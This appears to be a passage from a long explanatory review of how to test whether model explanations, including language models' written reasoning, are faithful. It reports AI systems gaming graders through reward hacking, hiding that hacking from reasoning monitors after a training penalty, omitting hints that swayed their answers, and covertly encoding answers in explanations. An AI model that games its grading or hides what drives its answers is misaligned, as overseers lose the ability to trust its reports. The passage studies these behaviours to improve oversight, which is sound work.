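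They compared three ways of ranking words, along with a random ranking. One was attention, the weights that a language model itself puts on words as it combines them. These are the results for film reviews, where "agreement" measures how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked as evidence:

| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
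|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. One dataset consists of reports of clinical trials, and medical doctors marked some of its evidence. Attention scored 0.506 for agreement there, against 0.014 for a random ranking, but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random. (The model was poor at that task, so there may have been little for any explanation to find.)

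LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, but the test may favour it, because LIME also works by deleting words and watching the output. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that once an evaluator has chosen how to alter inputs, someone can always design an explanation method that scores best on those alterations.

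Other researchers use the same names for different calculations. Sun counts how often the predicted label changes, not how far the probability falls. With a cut-off of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would count in full, while a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would not count at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a further measure, which checks whether the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. SHAP always passes this check, so passing is not evidence that it credited the right inputs.

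### Inputs the model has never seen

A removal test may run the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. If the evaluator deletes every order from the record of a patient in septic shock, the record describes a critically ill patient whom nobody has treated. The training data may include no such record, and the model's output could change because the record is unusual.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Removing a random 90% of the pixels from photographs cut an image network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs with missing pixels.

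Comparing an explanation's ranking with a random one doesn't fully solve the problem, because removing the same number of inputs under each ranking can leave records that are strange to different degrees.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a developer could also exploit this weakness on purpose. They changed how a system behaved on the cut-down texts that only an evaluator would use, while keeping its predictions and explanations on ordinary film reviews the same. The comprehensiveness score of its attention-based explanations still rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above 0.38, the best score of any genuine method on the unaltered system.

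This was deliberate manipulation, so it doesn't show how misleading the scores are when the developer is honest. But it is a good reason not to accept the scores from a company trying to sell a model.

Researchers still use both scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models and justifies this by citing a 2022 comparison in which they identified faithful explanations more often than four other measures did. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, that comparison checked how often each measure scored faithful explanations above random ones, which is a fairly easy test.

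### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution was to retrain the model after removing the inputs. Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works like this:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
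4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the explanation method.

The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so test images with missing pixels now resemble its training data. If its accuracy is still low, the missing pixels probably contained information needed for the task.

Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. Once they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

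On photographs, the gradient, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only methods that combined many noisy estimates in certain ways did clearly better. Two other tests had ranked the gradient and Guided Backprop in opposite orders, so all three tests gave different results for these two methods.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that, after retraining, the evaluator is no longer testing the network that produced the explanations. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more informative about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model. Suppose the hospital removes antibiotic orders and retrains its model. If orders for blood cultures carry the same information, the new model can use those and be just as accurate. The test would then suggest that antibiotic orders didn't matter, even if the old model had depended entirely on them.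 Hooker and colleagues recommend removing more and more inputs and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would show when the last substitute had been removed.

The retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes are a new cue. If an explanation method always highlights the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize.

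The shape of the removed area also affects the retrained network's accuracy. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset without using any explanation to choose the pixels. The retrained network was right 71% of the time when they removed scattered pixels, but 28% of the time when they removed a single rectangle in a random place. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle can hide the bird's whole head.

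They then blurred the heat maps from real explanation methods. Blurring turns scattered dots into solid patches but adds no information about the model, because it uses only the map. The blurred maps got better ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also scored better in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant of the test designed to reduce such distortions. Some of the improvements were small, but the pattern is too consistent to be chance. A good ROAR score may therefore mean only that a method draws solid shapes.

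### Planting the answer

Another approach is to plant a decisive cue in the data or the model and check whether the explanation method finds it. Yona and Greenfeld did this with pictures of an espresso beside a baboon.

The evaluator can plant the cue in the data. Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* does this for tabular data. Each artificial dataset has 10,000 rows and 48 inputs. Different rules decide the labels of different rows, and the dataset records which inputs each rule used. An explanation scores well if it finds those inputs, puts them in the right order and leaves out the others. Moustafa has so far tested LIME and a similar method, Anchor, and reports only that their strengths differed.

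The record shows how the data were made, not what a model learned. Moustafa trained a standard model on each of 4,082 datasets and kept 11, ranging from the model's best results to its worst. Where the model did badly, it had presumably not learned the rules, so a faithful explanation wouldn't match the record. The overall score also gives complex datasets more weight. If the model did worst on those, as seems likely, the score relies most on the reference answers that are least likely to describe the model.

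Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model to use a known cue. Rawal and colleagues used models that made decisions about loans or crime from a single input, the person's sex or race. The models followed an earlier design intended to make LIME and SHAP wrongly identify a harmless decoy as the input used. Rawal and colleagues then wrote some explanations that named the true input and others that named a decoy, and checked which ones the usual tests scored higher.

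Two of these tests slightly alter a person's data. One changes the inputs that the explanation identifies as important and checks for a large change in the output. The other changes the unimportant inputs and checks for a small change. Across ten versions of the models, the test of important inputs rated the true explanation higher seven times, and the test of unimportant inputs did so only three times. The models were designed to behave misleadingly on altered data, so these tests would probably do better on an ordinary model. But a company with something to hide could also build a model that behaves misleadingly on altered data.

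An evaluator can also test an explanation method on data without cues to the label. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses a setting in which neither particular words nor their positions should help the model predict the label. If an explanation method still consistently favours the first word, for example, that preference probably comes from the method.

It is hard to know how far results from planted models carry over to ordinary ones. A planted model may rely on one strong input, while a hospital model may combine 22, some of which matter only together. Neither Moustafa nor Rawal and colleagues tested whether the methods that do best on planted models also do best on ordinary ones, and it isn't clear how anyone could, since we don't know in advance which inputs an ordinary model uses. Failure on a planted model is therefore more informative than success, because a method that can't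 find the only input a model uses is unlikely to handle 22, while a method that finds it may still fail on a harder model.

A hospital could add a meaningless code to most sepsis cases in a copy of its own records, then train a copy of its model on them. This would give a far more realistic test than an artificial dataset. The hospital would first have to check that the copied model had learned to use the code, and the test would still not be on the model used on the ward.

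### Predicting what the model will do

If someone understands why a model gives its outputs, they should be able to predict what it will do next. Simulatability is a measure of this. The evaluator shows people explanations of some outputs and asks them to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. A comparison group does the same without explanations:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

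The evaluator checks each prediction against the model's actual output, whether or not that output is medically right. Each prediction is therefore clearly right or wrong, unlike a doctor's opinion that an explanation seems reasonable.

The choice of new inputs matters a lot. Suppose the hospital model raises an alert whenever staff have ordered antibiotics. Among 100 new patients, the vital signs and the antibiotic orders agree on whether to raise an alert for 80 and disagree for 20. A physician who has seen no explanations will probably assume that the model uses vital signs.

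| The physician has seen | Correct, all 100 patients | Correct, 80 where signs and orders agree | Correct, 20 where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Unfaithful explanations listing vital signs | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Faithful explanations listing orders | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The faithful explanations gain 20 percentage points, while the unfaithful ones gain nothing. But if the evaluator had tested only patients whose signs and orders agreed, the two kinds would have looked equally good.

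Explanations can also leak the model's prediction. If the text beside each new patient ends with "so sepsis is likely", anyone can predict an alert without understanding the model. Hsia and colleagues describe a less obvious leak, in which a system could reveal its predictions without explaining them by highlighting a full stop whenever the prediction was positive and a comma whenever it was negative.

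Automated versions of the test are also vulnerable. In one, called EVAL-X, a separate model tries to recover the right label from the highlighted words alone. Its designers wanted to catch explanations that covertly encode the answer, but Hsia and colleagues got the best possible scores with two simple schemes that did this.

The safest precaution is to have people study explanations for past patients, then predict the model's outputs for new patients without explanations. Alternatively, the evaluator can alter a patient's record and ask people whether the output would change. If the evaluator chooses alterations that change the output in half of the cases, knowing the original output doesn't help people answer.

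Even with these guards, simulatability depends on the reader as well as the explanation. A faithful account of 22 interacting inputs may not help people predict the model's output because nobody can apply it, while an unfaithful account may help a lot if it names something that usually accompanies the real cause. Measuring simulatability is also expensive. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods. Just one in seven tested the methods on users, and one in three offered only anecdotes.

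### AXE: testing without a reference answer

Rawal and colleagues cite six user studies in support of the idea that explanations should help people predict a model's behaviour, and they devised a way of measuring this without the people. They began with three principles for any test of an explanation of a single output:

- **Local contextualization**: the best explanation may differ from one patient to the next, so the test should not always prefer the same one.
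- **Model relativism**: the best explanation may differ from one model to the next, even for the same patient.
- **On-manifold evaluation**: the score should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic inputs. (The "manifold" is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.)

A standard list of sepsis signs violates the first two principles. A doctor's reasons for a particular patient satisfy local contextualization but not model relativism, because they stay the same no matter which model the hospital installs. Removal tests violate the last principle.

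The AXE test needs a set of patient records, with the model's output and an explanation for each. It never runs the model on altered records.

1. For one patient, take the n inputs with the largest numbers in the explanation, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Find the k patients who are most similar on those inputs alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the patient.
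4. Repeat for every patient. The score is the share of outputs predicted correctly.

Suppose a model has two inputs and outputs yes whenever the first is positive. An explanation that names the first input leads to neighbours with the same output, so the prediction is right and the score is close to 1. An explanation that names the second input leads to neighbours with a mixture of outputs, and the score is about 0.5.

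AXE ranked the true explanation highest in all ten versions of the models that decided by race or sex. It did much better than the tests that altered people's data, but this doesn't show that it would find the right inputs in a hospital.

An input can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. If the vital signs pointed the same way as the staff's orders for 98 patients in 100, a list of vital signs could score about 0.98 as an explanation of a model that relied only on the orders. That explanation would easily pass the test because it is plausible and predicts the output well, even though it is unfaithful to the model.

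AXE also discards the signs that show whether a feature counted for or against a prediction. In one of Rawal and colleagues' examples, SHAP listed body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME listed it as evidence for diabetes in the same prediction. AXE can't show which was right. An explanation that listed low blood pressure as reassuring could get a perfect score.

A bad explanation can also get a high raw score. The decoys scored between 0.68 and 0.77. If three-quarters of a model's outputs are the same, an irrelevant input with plenty of neighbours will score about 0.75, so the evaluator needs to compare AXE scores with the score of a random explanation.

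### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Developers often have several models that predict about equally well, which researchers call a Rashomon set. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations should help developers choose between these models by showing how they differ, and that scoring explanations against a fixed reference answer discourages this. If three models all flag the same patient, and the evaluator scores each explanation against one doctor's list of reasons, each explanation scores highest if it repeats that list.

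The problem can remain even when the reference comes from the model. Suppose one linear model gives two inputs weights of 0.7 and 0.3, another gives them 0.5 and 0.3, and a third gives them 0.99 and 0.01, so that the second input hardly matters. An explanation that ranks the first input higher and gives both a plus sign gets a perfect score for all three models on any measure that uses only ranks and signs. A measure that compared the actual numbers would detect the differences, so this objection applies only to coarse scoring.

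The 2026 paper repeats the results of the earlier experiment, so it adds an argument but no new evidence that AXE can tell such models apart. AXE's ability to do so depends on how often the models' outputs differ. Two models that are each right for 900 of 1,000 patients could make all their mistakes on different patients, and so disagree about 200 patients. The correct explanations could then get different AXE scores for the two models.

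If two models agree about every patient, AXE can't distinguish them. It uses only the patients' data, the outputs and the explanations, so any given explanation gets the same score for both models. Rawal and colleagues consider this correct, because they think models that behave identically on realistic data should have the same explanation. That was reasonable in their experiment, where the models did use the same input on real people. But two hospital models could agree about every past patient even if one relied on symptoms and the other on orders.

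A physician who sees one patient's data, output and explanation has the same difficulty. AXE uses hundreds of outputs instead of one, which helps, but not if the two cues always occur together. To separate the cues, the hospital has to find a patient with only one of them or alter a record so that it contains only one. Altering a record means running the model on an input that may be unrealistic, which AXE was meant to avoid.

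### When the tests disagree

Several tests may each rank a different explanation highest. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, proves that this can happen even when every measurement is exact.

Their example has four inputs, A to D, and a model that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. They compare three explanations using comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a measure called infidelity. Infidelity treats the numbers in an explanation as predictions of how far the score will fall, and averages the squared errors:

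infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

| Numbers given to A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing each input, but A and B alone produce a score of only 1. C and D look unimportant because each can replace the other. Removing one of them lowers the score by 1 or 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 19.

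The example is artificial and doesn't show how often real explanations produce such conflicts. But inputs that work together or substitute for one another are common in medicine, so conflicts are probably not rare.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because an explanation doesn't say exactly what it is claiming. "Procalcitonin, breathing rate and blood pressure" could mean that the risk would fall without these inputs, that they are enough to produce the risk by themselves, or that they have the three largest individual effects. All three claims are about the model, and one can be true while another is false. Looking for the most accurate test therefore won't settle the matter. The evaluator has to decide what the explanation is supposed to claim and then specify three things:

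- which altered inputs to compare with the original, including what replaces a removed value and which inputs change together
- what change in the output would count in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one score

Letters to rejected loan applicants are an example of what is at stake. US lenders must tell these applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a form of SHAP. Their method compares the applicant with an approved one and divides the difference in their scores among the possible reasons.

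Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally between the two linked factors, so each gets 2. A letter with room for two reasons therefore names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either linked factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

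Removing one factor at a time would work in this case, but it would fail if a penalty applied whenever either of two factors was bad. With both bad, fixing only one would leave the penalty in place, so the test would attribute the penalty to neither.

The letter's purpose does settle some of the choices. The letter has to explain why the lender rejected the application, so Shanklin and colleagues think the applicant should be compared with someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo researchers' own example used a much stronger applicant. For a sepsis screen, the equivalent might be a patient just below the threshold for an alert, not a healthy person. Evaluators should make these choices before they see the scores. Shanklin and colleagues describe eight measures of faithfulness, and a developer who tried them all could probably find one that made a favourite method look good.

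### Are these tests sounder than expert agreement?

In principle, the tests that run the model are sounder than a physician's verdict. A physician can't distinguish two models that give the same output for the same patient, but an evaluator using a removal test might, because the evaluator runs the model on a new input. Even a flawed test of this kind uses evidence about the model that the physician doesn't have.

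Some of these tests work poorly in practice. The two that alter people's data often failed on the planted cases, and when Rawal and colleagues applied them to ordinary models, random explanations scored particularly well. A hospital that used these two tests to choose its explanations might do no better than one that asked its doctors to choose.

Using both tests helps because they have different weaknesses. Removal tests can give wrong results when the altered records are unusual, and AXE can give wrong results when cues occur together. An unfaithful explanation can pass both only if the inputs it names usually occur with the ones the model actually uses, and removing them also disturbs the model for some other reason. This combination is less likely than either problem alone.

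An evaluator can also measure how often a test passes explanations known to be wrong. As with experts' agreement, a pass is strong evidence only if unfaithful explanations rarely pass. The hospital could check its doctors the same way, by mixing deliberately unfaithful explanations with faithful ones and counting how many of each they approve. In both checks, the wrong explanations have to come from planted cases, so the results apply to the hospital's own model only as far as the planted models resemble it.

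## Testing what language models say about their own reasoning

Expert agreement is weakest as a test when the explanation is a language model's own written reasoning, because a model that has learned from expert writing can give the reasons an expert would give, regardless of how it reached its answer.

A model can give nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected questions that a model had answered in opposite ways under different conditions, and compared the reasoning behind each answer. The reasoning for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning for matching answers. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning cited specific facts for one answer and a lack of knowledge for the other. Text similarity is a crude measure, since one word can reverse an argument. Still, an expert who found the reasoning for one answer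 convincing might well have found the reasoning for the opposite answer convincing too.

### Adding a hint

Evaluators can test a model's written reasoning by adding a cue to the prompt that may influence its answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test, called cue insertion, in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased the prompts for hard reasoning tasks, for example by suggesting an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The biases changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

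Young's own version works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

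If the hint caused the switch, reasoning that attributes the answer entirely to chemistry has left out something decisive, however good the chemistry is.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write at length before they answer. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions, including 198 in graduate-level science that experts had written and checked. With the five kinds of text hint, the models switched to the hinted answer about a third of the time and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models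 did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

The higher figures don't show that reasoning became more faithful between the two studies. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was probably more generous, and the model may have changed.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, investigated the judging separately by scoring the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. A keyword search alone gave a rate of 74.4%. The other two methods were a keyword search with language models judging the unclear cases, and a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case:

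| Hint | Keywords plus model judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose C last time | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question give C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives C | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. If the reasoning begins "The professor favours C, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to C, it mentions the professor, but a reader would think that the argument led to the answer. The two methods also rank models differently. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under one and seventh under the other.

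The stricter question is closer to what a physician needs to know. But Young did not check either method against human judgments, so we can't rely on the absolute figures in either column.

Models may also sometimes be right not to mention a hint, because they can switch answers by chance. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the first position, and models switched to it about 3% of the time. If chance alone caused that many switches, it could account for up to 29% of the switches that followed "you chose C last time", a hint that rarely worked. Excluding those switches would raise that hint's acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 50%. The correction would be much smaller for the hints that worked more often.

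A bigger limitation is that these hints are all misleading. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. So a model that usually acknowledges misleading hints may not acknowledge the ordinary, useful cues in a patient's record.

It also matters which text the physician sees. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, although a short answer may leave out most of the reasoning before it. In either case, a hospital that displays only the final answer would show physicians the less informative text.

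The omissions are worse when models get their information from documents they retrieve, as they increasingly do. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences. In one scenario, the question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue about the user's politics was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and came either in the user's message or through a software tool that the model appeared to have called.

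Gema and colleagues then took the answers that followed the user's preference and counted how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it would tailor the answer. All 15 models did this less often when the clue came through the tool, even though the text was identical. It was also less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Similarly, when a hospital model searches a patient's notes, a colleague's suspicion of sepsis implied there could influence the output without appearing in the reasons. However, the study tested opinions, not diagnoses.

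An instruction to attribute all information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the tool and the user's message on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed clues in the user's message without saying so.

### Changing the question

A counterfactual test asks whether the explanation correctly implies what the model would do if the input were different. The evaluator reads the explanation, works out how the model should answer a changed question, and then asks it. Suppose a language model recommends a sepsis alert and writes that procalcitonin is high and blood pressure is low. The evaluator makes two changes to the record and runs each version 30 times. The results might be as follows:

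| Record | What the explanation implies | Alerts in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 27 |
| Procalcitonin and blood pressure made normal | Far fewer alerts | 25 |
| Antibiotic orders removed | Little change | 4 |

The explanation is wrong about both changes. A physician who only read it would have had no reason to object.

To measure how much an explanation contributes, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor P guess the model's answer twice:

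first guess = P(x, y, x′)

second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y is the model's answer, x′ is the changed input and e is the explanation. The explanation is useful to the extent that the predictor guesses the model's answer to x′ correctly more often with e than without it, so this is a form of simulatability test. The predictor can be a person or another language model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people read a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question and then predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

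Predictors have to avoid answering the question themselves. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells its predictor that the model makes mistakes and not to assume it will answer even a simple question correctly. A medical expert could easily make this error by predicting what the model should say.

The hardest part is finding changes to the prompt that affect a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this with an AI agent that looks for odd behaviour in a model's ordinary responses, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, a model called Gemma was explaining a short program. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that a function given the inputs 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The inputs' names, "max"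 and "min", had apparently misled the model, since the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses when the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

The agent also writes an explanation of each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues often found these explanations compelling, but they expected many to be partly wrong and scored only the measured effects of the edits. They were cautious even though these explanations, unlike a model's usual account of itself, were already backed by experiments.

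Self-explanations have done poorly in specialised work, as with the symptoms that models cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied the data-management task of deciding whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. They asked three language models to explain their decisions on ten datasets, both by scoring how much each field or word had contributed and by giving a changed record that would reverse the decision. An evaluator can check the changed record by running the model on it.

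The self-explanations often changed with the wording of the request and were only weakly faithful. The two kinds also agreed poorly with each other. Explanation methods that test a model from outside were significantly more trustworthy, although the scoring may have favoured them, as removal tests may favour LIME. They also need far more computation from a large model.

Teofili and colleagues then used the self-explanations as first guesses to guide the outside methods, which cut computation by up to a factor of ten while keeping the quality comparable. So the self-explanations seem to have contained some information about what the models used, though they were too unreliable to accept unchecked.

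### Editing the written steps

Intervention tests check whether the answer depends on the written steps at all. Young credits Lanham and colleagues with applying several such tests to Claude models. The evaluator can cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer. If the answer is the same wherever the cut comes, the later steps probably weren't needed. The evaluator can also insert a mistake into the reasoning, such as changing "blood pressure is 85" to "blood pressure is 125", and see whether the answer changes. Rewording the steps checks whether the answer depends on their meaning or on the exact words. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

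When a model ignores a mistake inserted into its reasoning, the result is hard to interpret, because the correct blood pressure is still in the patient's record and the model may have noticed the discrepancy. The edited reasoning may also be unlike anything the model would write, and removal tests on hospital records have the same problem.

Reasoning can pass this test and still omit part of what led to the recommendation. Suppose antibiotic orders prompt the model to list worrying symptoms, and the list leads it to recommend an alert. If the evaluator deletes the list, the recommendation changes, so the reasoning passes even though it never mentions the orders. Cue insertion could expose this omission, so the two tests work well together.

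A model may be able to answer an easy question without writing out any reasoning. Cutting the reasoning then has no effect on the answer, but the reasoning could still accurately describe how the model got there.

### Training a model to have a known habit

Researchers can also plant the reason in the model itself. They train the model to have a habit and conceal it, such as pursuing a secret objective, and then test whether people find the habit more easily with a particular tool than without one. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as a prominent way to measure how useful tools for understanding models are. Similarly, a hospital could train a copy of its language model to recommend an alert whenever staff have ordered antibiotics, then ask the copy for its reasons. If the copy cited only vital signs, the hospital would know that the explanation was incomplete.

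Tools that work on planted habits may not work on natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that had helped in these games, all of which turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. They gave the tools to an AI agent that had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's natural behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from reading the transcript alone, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

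The descriptions from all three tools usually covered both the behaviour and what the edit changed. But when the researchers checked the contents of one tool's descriptions, they found that these stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Training a habit into a model on a narrow set of examples may leave unusually obvious traces, which would make planted habits easier to find.

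### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Developers could try to improve written reasoning by rewarding the kind that experts approve of. A training run at Google shows that applying rewards and penalties to this text can go wrong. Google had been penalising reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. In this run, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

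Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Over the same period, signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning might therefore have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

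If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to fall, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, because models often learn to hack during training anyway.

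If a hospital rewarded a model for explanations that pleased physicians, it would create a similar pressure. Explanations that cited antibiotic orders would score lower. The model could raise its score by no longer relying on the orders, or by still relying on them but not mentioning them. Physicians' approval would rise in both cases, which is a practical example of the general objection to optimising for plausibility.

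Google's result makes this outcome more likely but doesn't prove that it would happen. It comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the run penalized hacking rather than rewarding the model for sounding like a doctor. At the end, the model still made some mention of most of its hacks in its reasoning. Models can also omit things from their reasoning without pressure on the text. Young reports that when the models in Anthropic's 2025 study were rewarded only for outcomes, they learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

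Developers can instead reward explanations for passing tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and checked each prediction by making the edit. The models improved on new behaviours, on prompts from a different source, and on hint tests that they hadn't trained on. But training them to write open-ended explanations, the kind a physician would read, gave weaker and mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training* gained 35 percentage points when prompts contained hints but only two on more general questions. A model that does well on one kind of test may therefore have learned only that test.

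### When written reasoning is still informative

When a model's reasoning leaves out a hint, the rest of the reasoning can still be useful, as Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued in a 2025 post for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. According to the post's title, reasoning may be "highly informative" despite being unfaithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites the post. Young credits Baker and colleagues with the distinction between reasoning that perfectly matches a model's internal calculation and reasoning that is only correlated with the behaviour an overseer cares about. The second standard is much easier to meet and is often enough for catching problems.

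The case for expert review is strongest when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. Suppose a drug's dose depends on a long calculation from a patient's age, weight and kidney function. If the model gets the dose wrong whenever it has to answer immediately, but right when it can write out the steps first, then its answer probably depends in part on those steps. An evaluator can check by changing an intermediate result and seeing whether the dose changes with it. If it does, a pharmacist who reads the steps can find real errors in the calculation.

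One method goes further by having the model translate a question into a computer program, then running the program to get the answer. Young notes that this makes the reasoning faithful by construction but doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be translated into a program. Even where the method works, such as in calculating a drug dose, the program shows how the dose was calculated but not why the model chose that drug. The model could have chosen it before the calculation began because of a consultant's preference in the patient's notes.

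When a model doesn't need to write out its steps, its reasoning may do little to help another model detect what influenced its answer. Gema and colleagues asked an AI monitor to detect when answers had followed a user's preference. With access to the reasoning, the monitor scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reasoning raised its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the clue to the user's preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the clue came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the reasoning, and did so in all cases.

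Investigators can still use a model's written reasoning as one piece of evidence. Anthropic describes treating it cautiously when examining models' misbehaviour, and comparing it with what happens in similar runs or after removing part of the setup. Investigators also have to reassess how much weight it deserves for each new model, because a more capable model may do a calculation internally that its predecessor had to write down.

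## Usefulness tests and the questions experts can answer

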